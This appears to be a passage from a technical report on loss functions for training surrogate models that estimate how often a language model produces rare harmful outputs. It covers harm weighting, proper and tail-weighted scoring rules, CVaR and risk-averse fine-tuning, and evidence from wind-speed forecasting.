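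Take a harmful outcome with a probability of 0.001 and give it a weight of 100, with a weight of 1 for everything else. The surrogate's best estimate of its probability is

(100 × 0.001) / (100 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.999) = 0.091.

A red team looking for examples might find this surrogate useful, since it produces harmful outputs ninety-one times as often. It greatly overestimates their probability, but dividing the fitted odds by 100 corrects the error. The fitted odds are 0.091 to 0.909, or about 0.1, so the corrected odds are about 0.001, which is a probability of about 0.001.

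Weighting and then correcting has two advantages over plain training. First, the weight makes the penalty for halving the event's fitted probability about a hundred times larger, while leaving the penalty for errors on harmless outputs unchanged. Second, the probability of harm is easier to estimate. Ten thousand draws from the weighted surrogate contain about 910 harmful outputs, enough to estimate its probability of harm to within about 3%, whereas the same number from an unweighted surrogate would contain about ten, for an error of about 30%.

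For the correction to work, the researcher has to know the weights, and none of them can be zero, because the correction can't recover a region that the loss ignored. Training must also have reached the weighted density. If the surrogate lacks the capacity to fit that density, or if training stops early, the odds are distorted by some factor other than 100, and dividing by 100 won't correct them. With graded weights, the researcher divides f(y) by w(y) and rescales the result to sum to one. Text has too many possible outputs to sum over, so the researcher instead averages over the surrogate's own samples, weighting each by 1/w(y).

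The weight also adds no data, so it has no effect when the sample contains no harmful output. Researchers often address this by adding extra dangerous examples to the training set without importance weights. This has the same effect as harm weighting with w = R/P, so the surrogate needs the same correction.

### Weighting inputs and weighting outcomes

A surrogate of a language model usually predicts the output y for a given prompt x, and a weight that depends only on x is much safer. At any one prompt it multiplies the entire loss by the same number, so the best prediction there is still the true distribution of outputs. Giving dangerous-looking prompts a weight of 100 makes the surrogate more accurate on those prompts, at the expense of the others if its capacity is limited. Giving dangerous outputs a weight of 100 raises the predicted probability of harm on every prompt, from 0.001 to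 0.091 on one, say, and from 0.5 to 0.99 on another. (To get an overall rate of harm from a surrogate with weighted inputs, the researcher still has to average its predictions over the original input distribution D.)

Weights that depend on the outputs are easy to mistake for input weights. Suppose a team runs the target once on each prompt and gives extra weight to the prompts that led to harm. Because these weights depend on the outputs, the fitted probabilities of harm will be too high. The team can avoid this by running the target again on all the prompts, keeping the weights from the first run and training only on the new outputs.

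The same distinction applies to language-model training, which adds up a separate loss for each token (a word or piece of a word). A weight that depends only on the preceding text leaves the best prediction unchanged, but a weight that depends on the token itself makes heavily weighted tokens look more common than they are. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) treats per-token weights as a form of data curation, and a token with a weight of 100 does have the same effect on the loss as a hundred copies of it.

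### Proper scoring rules

A loss can also emphasise the harmful region without needing correction afterwards. A scoring rule S(F, y) assigns a penalty to a forecast F when the outcome is y. It is proper if, whatever distribution G the outcomes follow, no forecast F has a lower expected penalty than G. It is strictly proper if every forecast other than G has a higher expected penalty. The log loss is strictly proper, but multiplying it by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.

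Lerch and colleagues show by simulation that an improper score can favour a biased forecaster over a perfect one. Each outcome comes from a normal distribution with a variance of 2/3 around a mean that changes from case to case. The perfect forecaster knows the mean, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster's average log loss is 1.22 and the extremist's is 5.90. But when only the highest 5% of outcomes count, the extremist has the lower loss, 1.88 compared with 2.30. The same problem arises in training, because a surrogate trained only on disasters will learn to predict disaster.

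Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, proposed a proper alternative, the censored likelihood. For weights between 0 and 1, with lower scores better, it is

−w(y) ln f(y) − (1 − w(y)) ln(1 − Σ w(z)f(z)),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outcomes. If w is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for harmless ones, the sum is just q, the surrogate's total probability of harm. A harmful output then costs −ln f(y), and a harmless one costs −ln(1 − q) regardless of its content.

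Both terms need a minus sign when lower scores are better. *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (2008), the working paper behind the 2011 article, gives both terms a plus because it treats higher scores as better. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) has a plus before the second term, apparently by mistake. Training with that formula would reward the surrogate for predicting harm when none occurred, and q would climb towards 1.

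With 0-or-1 weights, the censored likelihood corresponds exactly to part of forward KL. In the notation of the previous section, a surrogate's expected score exceeds the best possible one by

kl(p, q) + p · KL(P_A‖Q_A),

which is the earlier split of forward KL without its last term, the one for harmless outputs. Underestimating a rare event therefore costs no more than before. However, small errors in the body now cost nothing, so they no longer compete with the harmful region for the surrogate's capacity.

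However, a surrogate trained this way may make arbitrary predictions in the body of the distribution. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues point out that a score with 0-or-1 weights is proper but not strictly proper, and may have many best solutions. They therefore add γ times the weighted score to the ordinary one. The sum is strictly proper, but errors in the body again compete with errors in the tail. γ has to exceed 33 for the sum to penalise the thousandfold underestimate in the first section more than the small error on a fifty-fifty choice.

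The conditional likelihood, as Diks and colleagues call it, leaves out the sum and scores only the distribution within the harmful region. It corresponds to p · KL(P_A‖Q_A) alone, so it ignores q. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) corrects this by adding any proper score for the event's probability. In *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025) instead extend censoring to other scores and other kinds of outcome, including non-numerical ones, by treating everything outside the region of interest as a single outcome.

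De Punder and colleagues also note that the excess penalty under a strictly proper score is always a Bregman divergence, and that forward KL is the only f-divergence among these. Chi-square is another f-divergence, so no proper score for individual outputs has it as its excess penalty. A designer who wants to penalise large relative errors as heavily as chi-square does has to estimate ratios of P to Q, which is difficult.

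### The threshold-weighted CRPS

Gneiting and Ranjan's alternative applies when the outcome is a single number, such as a danger score for each output. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, goes through every possible threshold z and compares F(z), the predicted probability that the outcome is at most z, with what happened:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted version multiplies the square by w(z). The weight depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, so every case counts at every threshold and the score stays proper. If w is 1 above a threshold τ and 0 below it, the result equals the ordinary CRPS after moving every outcome and every prediction below τ up to τ, as Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training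 statistical post-processing models*. They also give a version that needs only samples from the surrogate:

average of |v(X) − v(y)| − ½ · average of |v(X) − v(X′)|,

where v(x) is the larger of x and τ, and X and X′ are draws from the surrogate.

This is convenient for language models, since nobody has to calculate the density of a danger score. But the scoring rule squares differences between probabilities, so it barely penalises missing a very rare event, as with the squared error that the Alignment Research Center uses. At any one threshold, a surrogate that gives zero probability to a one-in-a-million event has an expected excess penalty of 10⁻¹², the same as one that doubles the event's probability. The wind-speed trials used thresholds that a few per cent or more of observations exceed, where squaring the differences is much less of a problem.

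### The total probability of harm

The censored likelihood has a different practical problem, because q must be computed from the surrogate at every training step. This is easy when the outcome is a single number. Diks and colleagues used standard library functions when the region had a sharp boundary, and averaged over a million simulated draws when it didn't. For text, q is a sum over every harmful output the surrogate could produce, and random draws from the surrogate will rarely include any of them. Calculating the loss therefore requires estimating the probability of a rare event, which the surrogate was supposed to make easier.

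Dropping the awkward term leaves the ordinary log loss plus γ times the first term, which is harm weighting with a weight of 1 + γ, so the odds need correcting again. A researcher could instead estimate q by importance sampling from a proposal rich in harmful outputs, provided that the proposal has good coverage. She could also build the surrogate in two stages, one that predicts whether the output will be harmful and one that then generates an output of that kind. The first stage gives q directly, but only if the second stage's outputs match the prediction. If one in a thousand of the supposedly harmless outputs is in fact harmful, a q of one in a million is far too low.

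### When the choice of proper score matters

Every strictly proper score is lowest at the true distribution, so with unlimited data and a surrogate that can represent the truth, training on any of them gives the same result and weighting does not help. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces a related result to Shimodaira, who showed in 2000 that when the model class contains the truth, importance weights may have no effect and ordinary maximum likelihood is the best choice for large samples.

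When the model class doesn't contain the true distribution, the surrogate has to make errors somewhere, and the choice of score determines where. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues give a small example in which the only choice is how to mix two flawed forecasts. One is calibrated overall but not in the tail, and the other is correct above each case's mean but too spread out below it. On 100,000 simulated cases, minimising the log loss gives the first forecast 72% of the weight in the mixture. As they add more of the censored likelihood to the loss, the first forecast's weight falls towards zero.

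With limited data, the choice between ordinary and weighted likelihood matters even if the model class contains the true distribution. The ordinary likelihood uses typical values to help estimate the tail. If the outcomes are Gaussian, ten thousand typical values determine the tail very well, and a censored likelihood would discard most of that information. But if the outcomes aren't Gaussian, fitting a Gaussian to those values gives a confident tail estimate whose error may be enormous. A surrogate much smaller than its target is bound to be wrong somewhere, and a language model's typical outputs are unlikely to reveal much about its rare harmful ones. Both are reasons to give the tail some extra weight.

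### Weights that fade during long training

In the results above, the weights change the best fit or affect which errors are accepted, but Byrd and Lipton found that in large classifiers they may do neither. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The effect of the weights also faded in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases, but this took over 100 epochs, and such training normally lasts three or four.

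Weighting training examples eventually has little effect on a network that can get them all right. When the network gets an example right by a margin m, the loss on that example is about e^(−m). A weight of 100 makes the loss 100e^(−m), or about e^(−(m − 4.6)), which has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.6. The network can keep lowering the loss by increasing all the margins, and eventually a difference of 4.6 is negligible. Penalising large network weights limits this growth, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect of weighting the examples. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the margins and did not help. Removing examples of one class still changed the network's predictions.

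Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the fading formally, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and got the same result. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* objects that the early results all used losses that shrink exponentially. If the loss instead shrinks as a power of the margin, a weight multiplies the margin by a constant factor, so its effect does not become negligible. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) also cites work in which changing the loss restores the effect. However, *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that the effect of weights also fades under squared error, for linear models and very wide networks that can fit every training example exactly. In that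 setting, a penalty on large model parameters helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data clearly worse.

More recent work by Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explains why weights help early in training, before their effect fades. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network took until step 183 to tell the two rare digits apart. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, a class that is R times rarer takes about √R times as long to learn. Weights remove this delay but don't change the final state.

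These experiments and proofs concern classification and regression, and the fading carries over to density models only in part. It requires a model that can fit every training example perfectly at once. A density model cannot do this when the same context has several continuations, because their probabilities must add up to one. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) shows that the next-token loss reaches its lower bound when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a context occurs a thousand times and leads to harm once, a weight of 100 on the harmful example raises the best prediction for the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.091, and longer training does not remove this effect.

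But most long contexts in a text dataset occur only once. A large model trained on the dataset for enough epochs can memorise the single continuation of each, which puts it in the same position as the classifier. The same is true of a surrogate trained on one run per prompt to predict from the prompt whether the target's output will be harmful. Byrd and Lipton tested a very similar case by randomly flipping 5% of the labels. The network could still fit every example, and the weights still had little effect.

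Language-model training usually stops well before that point. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is five or six epochs. A surrogate's developers can also sample new outputs from the target instead of repeating old ones. The risk is greatest when they repeat a small set of harmful transcripts hundreds of times. If the weights no longer have any effect by then, dividing the odds by 100 gives an estimate a hundred times lower than the surrogate's own. Running the target several times on each prompt reduces this risk, because the surrogate then learns to match frequencies instead of memorising single outcomes.

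## Conditional value at risk: mathematics and fine-tuning trials

Training on conditional value at risk (CVaR) uses whichever examples currently have the highest losses, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which examples matter, as they do with a weighted likelihood. These are the examples the surrogate predicts worst, but they need not be harmful. Training on them also distorts the surrogate's probabilities, and part of the distortion is irreversible.

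### The definition and its limit on weights

Let L be the loss on a random case and α the fraction of worst cases that CVaR averages over (no longer the order of a divergence). Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that this average equals

CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊]/α },

where (L − t)₊ is the amount by which L exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. The best t is the loss that only a fraction α of cases exceed. If a hundred cases have losses of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and α is 0.05, the best t is 95. The average excess over all hundred cases is 0.15, so the formula gives 95 + 0.15/0.05 = 98, which is the average of the five largest losses. The formula is convenient because developers can adjust t and the model's parameters together, without first sorting the cases.

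A second form of CVaR shows how much influence a rare event can have. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) writes CVaR as the largest weighted average loss possible when the weights add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(αn), where n is the number of cases. An ordinary average gives every case a weight of 1/n, so CVaR can multiply a case's weight by at most 1/α. At α = 0.01, an event with probability 10⁻⁶ therefore gets at most 10⁻⁴ of the total weight.

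This limit makes CVaR's guarantee about rare events very weak. Suppose the CVaR of the log loss is K. An event with probability p of at most α can have a weight of p/α, and log losses on discrete outputs are never negative, so the average loss on the event is at most Kα/p. The surrogate's probability q for the event is therefore at least exp(−Kα/p). With K = 1, this lower bound is about 0.37 when p = α, but only exp(−10,000) when α = 0.01 and p is one in a million.

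A smaller α raises the limit on each example's weight but leaves fewer examples to learn from. At α = 0.01, only ten examples in a batch of 1,000 affect the update. A one-in-a-million event appears in about one batch in a thousand, and there it gets at most a tenth of the total weight. Giving it all the weight would require α = 10⁻⁶, and a batch would then need a million examples for one to affect the update.

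### What CVaR does to a density model

Minimising the CVaR of the log loss means choosing the surrogate distribution Q with the lowest average of −ln Q under the worst allowed reweighting of the target's distribution P. A reweighted distribution V is allowed if V(y) is at most P(y)/α for every output y. For any fixed V, the best Q is V itself, and its average loss is the entropy of V, which measures how spread out V is. The worst V is therefore the allowed distribution with the highest entropy. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* shows that this distribution is also the best choice for someone who has to pick Q before knowing V, so it is the fitted surrogate.

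Such a distribution is as even as the limit allows, so Q(y) is the smaller of P(y)/α and a constant c, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if three outcomes have probabilities (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) and α is 0.1, the limits are 9, 0.9 and 0.1, so c is 0.45 and the surrogate learns (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). It gives the rare outcome ten times its true probability, and it gives the other two equal probabilities although one is ten times as likely as the other. The CVaR of its log loss is 0.95, compared with 2.63 for the true distribution, but its average log loss is 0.81 instead of 0.36. The CVaR of the log loss is therefore not a proper scoring rule.

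A researcher who knew the weights could recover the true probabilities from a harm-weighted surrogate. In this CVaR example, multiplying the rare outcome's 0.1 by α gives its true probability, 0.01, but the researcher couldn't tell from the fitted surrogate which of the other two outcomes is the common one. In general, a researcher using CVaR can recover only the probabilities of the least probable outputs, which together hold at most a fraction α of the target's probability.

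The harmful event may not be among them. Imagine a target that gives one of a billion harmless answers, all equally likely, except that one time in a million it gives a fixed harmful answer. Each harmless answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁹, so the harmful one is a thousand times more probable than any of them and therefore easier to predict. At α = 0.01, the CVaR fit spreads its probability evenly over all the answers. The harmful answer gets 10⁻⁹, a thousandfold underestimate. (Selecting examples by a danger score instead of by their loss would avoid this, but that is simply harm weighting with weights of 0 and 1.)

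Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, describe the same problem in language models. They imagine a corpus of six possible sentences, one of them ungrammatical and extremely rare. With a small enough α, CVaR makes the ungrammatical sentence as likely as each of the others. They therefore apply CVaR to whole topics instead of single sentences, so that a few unusual sentences can't receive all the weight. Training then concentrated almost entirely on topics that are inherently less predictable, such as long news stories, so they subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest loss that any model could achieve on it.

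With both changes, the method worked for its intended purpose. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per word, so lower is better.) Training on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news raised the perplexity on reviews to 43, and topic-level CVaR reduced it by 5.5 points. But the method is designed for similar performance on every topic, so in the six-sentence example it gives news and reviews equal shares even though the corpus is mostly news. That suits a model whose future use is unknown, but a surrogate has to reproduce the target's actual proportions.

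If a surrogate's developers have access to the target's own probabilities, they can make a more exact correction by replacing the log loss on each output, −ln Q, with the log ratio ln(P/Q). The average log ratio is forward KL, which is positive unless Q equals P. CVaR is never less than the average, so it is also positive whenever Q differs from P. When Q equals P, every log ratio is zero and so is the CVaR, which makes the true distribution the only best fit.

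The limit on weights still applies, however. The first section described two surrogates, one that underestimates a one-in-a-million harmful event a thousandfold and one that assigns 51% and 49% to a fifty-fifty choice. At α = 0.01, the CVaR of the log ratio is about 0.0007 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The small error on the common choice therefore receives 29 times the penalty of the error on the harmful event. The factor under forward KL is 34, which is similar because CVaR increases both penalties about a hundredfold. The error on the harmful event receives the larger penalty only when α is below about one in 3,000, and a batch of 1,000 then has less than one active example on average.

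### When CVaR gives classifiers no advantage

A surrogate may also be a yes-or-no classifier that predicts whether an output will be harmful. Zhai and colleagues prove that CVaR gives such a classifier no advantage if each prediction is scored only as right or wrong. The loss is then always 0 or 1, so all mistakes are equally bad and there are no worse ones to concentrate on. The CVaR is the error rate divided by α, capped at 1, so any classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR.

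The proof assumes a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose instead that a system picks one of five classifiers at random for each prediction, that each is 90% accurate, and that no two of them misclassify the same case. The average accuracy is still 90%, but the expected loss on any case is at most 0.2. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore 0.2, whereas a single classifier with the same accuracy has a CVaR of 1. Random selection spreads the errors more evenly, which may be fairer to the people affected, but it does not reduce the total number of errors.

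### Exponential tilting

Exponential tilting, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, call tilted empirical risk minimisation, keeps the cases that CVaR ignores and increases the weight smoothly with the loss. The objective is

(1/s) · ln(average of exp(s × loss)).

As s approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as s grows, it approaches the single largest loss. Each example's weight in an update is proportional to exp(s × loss), so a rare case's weight can increase by far more than a factor of 1/α if its loss is high enough. In the cases Li and colleagues tried, training took at most two to three times as long as ordinary training. But a positive s also magnifies outliers, so a few wrongly recorded outputs could have a large effect.

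Tilting the log loss also flattens a density model, but the distortion is reversible. The best fit is P raised to the power 1/(1 + s) and rescaled to sum to 1. With s = 1, the distribution (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) becomes about (0.70, 0.22, 0.07). The outcomes keep their order, and squaring and rescaling the fitted probabilities restores the original ones.

If developers instead tilt the log ratio ln(P/Q), the objective is exactly the Rényi divergence of order 1 + s. The event bounds derived earlier then apply, but the divergence is difficult to estimate from samples.

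### Worst-case training over groups

Another option is to divide the training data into known groups and minimise the average loss on the worst-performing group. Even a rare group can then receive all the weight, as long as its members have been labelled. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on classifying birds shown against misleading backgrounds, identifying celebrities' hair colour, and judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The smallest group in each dataset made up about 1% of the examples.

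With ordinary settings the method made little difference on two of the three tasks. The networks fitted almost every training example, so no group had any loss left to reduce. On hair colour, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with or without it. The method helped once Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or heavily penalised large network weights. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy reached 86.0%, 88.3% and 77.7%, compared with 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% for ordinary, fully trained networks. Average accuracy was lower by 4.1, 3.0 and 1.1 points. (Sagawa and colleagues report average losses of 1–3 points, but they compare with ordinary networks that also stopped early, some of which had a worst-group accuracy below 10%.)

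For a surrogate, the groups should be sets of prompts, not outcomes. If the groups are "harmful" and "harmless" outcomes and the prompt doesn't help predict which will occur, the method equalises their losses, −ln q and −ln(1 − q). The surrogate then predicts a 50% chance of harm, whatever the true rate.

### Fine-tuning a model to avoid bad outputs

The main trials of CVaR on language models used it to train a policy, meaning a model that chooses what to write, to make bad outputs less likely. They did not train a surrogate, which has to give bad outputs the same probability as the target does. The trials are therefore evidence about whether training on CVaR is practical and what its drawbacks are, but not about whether it makes estimated probabilities more accurate.

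Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, modified reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model generates text, a reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. They trained GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J to continue film reviews positively or online comments without toxicity. For the first 30 steps, GPT-2 trained on all 128 continuations in each batch so that it could learn what good text looks like. Training then gradually dropped the best-scoring continuations until only the worst 40% (for reviews) or 20% (for Wikipedia comments) remained. On reviews, the batch reached its final size only at about step 185 of 194.

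Average reward rose in both comparisons that include it. For GPT-J on reviews, it rose from 1.01 with standard RLHF to 1.24, and from −1.51 to −1.11 on the most negative prompts. For GPT-2 on toxicity prompts, the average rose from 4.29 to 4.58, and the score on the worst prompts from 2.44 to 2.83. These averages come from single training runs. Over three runs of GPT-2 on reviews, the score on the worst prompts improved from −1.16 to −0.44, but the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51.

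The gain in reward came with a worse fit to real text. Perplexity on real positive or non-toxic passages was 4–7% higher than after standard RLHF. In further tests on reviews, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised both reward and perplexity, so some of the gain in reward may come from moving further away from ordinary language. In these results, "tail" refers to the most negative or toxic prompts, not to the model's rarest outputs.

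Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring a tail of outputs by sampling 64 responses to each prompt and averaging the worst ones. They also trained a single policy that takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is without retraining. A small extra network predicts the threshold t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. When they trained separate policies for each α, predicting the threshold usually worked better than Chaudhary and colleagues' method of discarding the best responses.

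The table gives their results for Pythia-70M, a very small open model, on film reviews, toxic comments and harmful requests. Higher scores are better. The fixed-α policies use Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

| Policy | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% | Harmful requests, worst 20% | Harmful requests, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 | −2.83 | −2.38 |
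| Trained at α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| One policy for all α | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

On reviews, concentrating on the tail raised the score over the worst 20% of responses from 0.29 to 0.66, but lowered the score over the worst 80%, the closest figure to an overall average, from 0.89 to 0.79. The policy trained at α = 0.9 scored lower on the worst 20% than the model with no fine-tuning, although review scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.25. On the other two tasks, the policy trained at α = 0.1 scored higher on both measures. The single policy came close to separately trained ones at every level tested, with about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time. Liu and colleagues found much the same pattern in a 2.8-billion-parameter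 Pythia model and, on harmful requests, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The smallest α in either set of trials was 0.1. At that level, a one-in-a-million output could have at most 0.001% of the weight, and the chance of seeing it at least once among 64 responses is about 0.006%. Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted way to choose α in any field that uses CVaR. Studies of energy systems, for example, often try standard values between 0.1 and 0.01.

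## Field data from weather forecasting: what training on extremes gains and costs

Weather forecasters can train the same model with several losses and then check each version against thousands of extremes that happened. Nobody has data like this on dangerous AI behaviour. In the weather trials, training on extremes made forecasts of strong winds slightly more accurate and much better calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities were closer to observed frequencies, but it usually made forecasts for ordinary days worse.

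### The wind-speed data

Wessel, Ferro and colleagues used two-day-ahead wind speed forecasts for 124 weather stations in the United Kingdom. The Met Office, the national weather service, runs its global weather model 18 times with slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the results indicates how uncertain the forecast is. These raw forecasts can be biased or have the wrong spread, so forecasters fit a second, statistical model to correct them.

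The simple statistical model takes the time of year and the mean and standard deviation of the 18 forecasts, and returns a truncated normal distribution, which is a Gaussian cut off at zero because wind speeds can't be negative. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues fitted it to data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested it on data from January 2021 to March 2022. One forecast per station per day gives up to 79,000 training cases and 56,000 test cases. They fitted a separate model for each of four groups of stations with similar winds. The baseline was a model trained on the ordinary CRPS, which scores the whole distribution.

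### Weighting by outcome

They first tried a weighting scheme that Hess and Boers had proposed for rainfall. It multiplies each case's CRPS by

w(y) = min(1, exp((y − a)/b)),

where y is the observed wind speed, a is the 90th percentile and b is the standard deviation. A case above the 90th percentile has a weight of 1, a case one standard deviation below it has 0.37, and a case two standard deviations below has 0.14.

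The weighted model's CRPS was 26.3% better than the baseline's on the extreme cases in the test data, but its Brier score was 18% worse. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an extreme and the outcome (1 if an extreme occurred, 0 if not). The model predicted extremes far too often. We would expect this bias from the earlier formula for outcome weights.

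Standard checks could easily have missed the problem. Testing the model only on windy days would have shown a large improvement, and its weighted loss was also 9.5% better on the test data. A team would make the same mistake if it trained a surrogate with extra weight on harmful outputs and then evaluated it only on held-out harmful outputs.

### Weighting by threshold

The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this bias because it is a proper score. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues trained models using only this score, with the threshold at each station's 80th or 90th percentile. On the test data, the score improved by an average of about 0.8% at the 80th percentile, with a largest gain of about 1.4%, and by an average of about 1.3% at the 90th, with a largest gain of about 2.5%.

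At the higher threshold, the ordinary CRPS of the truncated normal model got worse by 3.64%. The trade-off is even less favourable than it looks from the percentages, because the threshold-weighted score is only part of the CRPS, so a 1.3% gain in that score is less than 1.3% of the CRPS. Overall losses also increased almost linearly with gains in the tail.

A mixed loss adds γ times the threshold-weighted score to the ordinary CRPS. With γ = 20, it kept nearly all of the gain in the tail and reduced the decline in overall performance from 3.64% to 1.58%. With a truncated logistic distribution, which has heavier tails, the decline shrank from 2.85% to 1.75%. When very few observations exceeded the threshold, training on the tail alone could produce a badly wrong model, and the mixed loss protected against this.

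Linear pooling gives a similar compromise without a new training run. It averages the predictions of two finished models:

F_pool = λ · F_ordinary + (1 − λ) · F_tail.

At λ = 0.6, the pooled forecast kept most of the gain in the tail and avoided most of the overall loss. Users can change λ without retraining, unlike γ. Pooling does make the forecast more spread out. For a surrogate, pooling with this weight would mean drawing 60% of samples from an ordinarily trained model and 40% from a tail-trained one. Pooling could then lower the tail-trained model's probability for any event by at most a factor of 2.5, because that model supplies 40% of the samples.

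Models with training thresholds at the 60th, 80th, 90th and 95th percentiles each did well at thresholds near their own, but higher training thresholds led to worse forecasts of moderate winds. All four models did worse near the 99th percentile, so training on one level of severity did not guarantee good forecasts at a much higher one.

Training on the tail also needed a lot of data. When Wessel, Ferro and colleagues trained on random subsets of the stations, the threshold-weighted score improved consistently only if the subset was large enough. This took more stations for the 90th-percentile threshold than for the 80th, and more with one year of data than with 21 months. Training on a single station brought little benefit. Each station has about 640 training days, of which about 64 exceed its 90th percentile.

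A simulation in the same paper suggests that weighting can help even when the model class contains the true distribution. It used 1,000 draws from a mixture of a Gaussian and a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extremes whose parameter ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When both the Gaussian's centre and ξ were unknown, minimising the CRPS gave a precise estimate of the centre but could not identify ξ, while minimising the threshold-weighted score gave a precise estimate of ξ but could not identify the centre. When only ξ was unknown, both scores gave equally good estimates of it, although the weighted score did not use the exact values of at least 90% of the data.

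### A penalty for tail miscalibration

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues went on to train for calibration directly. By their definition, a forecaster is tail calibrated at a threshold t if two conditions hold:

- The average predicted probability of exceeding t equals the frequency with which outcomes exceed it.
- When an outcome does exceed t, its rank within the forecast's distribution above t is uniform. In a tenth of such cases, for example, the outcome falls in the top tenth of that distribution.

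The penalty combines the two. Let O be the observed number of exceedances divided by the number that the forecasts predict, and let q(u) be the u-quantile of the ranks, which equals u when they are uniform. The tail miscalibration is

TMCB = ∫ |O · q(u) − u| du, for u from 0 to 1.

Training minimises the CRPS plus γ times this penalty. The penalty is not a proper score, but it is zero for the true distribution, so adding it does not change the best solution when the model class contains that distribution.

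Both conditions are necessary. When Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues penalised only the ranks, the models improved the ranks by moving large amounts of probability above the threshold, and greatly overpredicted extremes.

The factor O makes the penalty unusually sensitive to underestimates. If the ranks are uniform, the penalty equals |O − 1|/2. A forecaster who predicts a thousandth of the true number of exceedances then gets a penalty of about 500, however rare the event is, whereas the CRPS and forward KL barely change when the event is rare enough. The penalty for overestimates is at most 0.5. But calculating O requires a count of the exceedances, so the penalty, like the earlier loss that contains p, doesn't help estimate the event's probability. It would be more useful for a surrogate that later makes predictions on other inputs.

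In the paper's simulated example, which mixes the two flawed forecasts described earlier, the mixture with the lowest log loss, 1.52, was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. A penalty on overall miscalibration moved all the weight to the forecast calibrated overall, which has a log loss of 1.53. The tail penalty moved all the weight to the forecast calibrated in the tail, which has a log loss of 1.58.

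### More flexible models

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues then applied the penalty to three-day-ahead wind forecasts for the same 124 stations and the same training and test periods. They set the threshold at 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded. They compared a linear model similar to the one in the earlier study, a neural network that also returned a truncated normal distribution, and a generative network that turned random noise into samples of wind speed, with no fixed shape for the distribution.

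The table shows changes relative to the same kind of model trained on the CRPS alone, with γ = 5. Positive numbers are improvements. The network results are averages over 100 training runs.

| Model | Added to the CRPS | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −4.77% | −1.16% | −187% | +65% |
| Linear | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.09% | +0.12% | −14% | +45% |
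| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.12% | −0.73% | −16% | +2% |
| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.11% | +0.28% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −0.98% | −2.03% | −42% | +57% |
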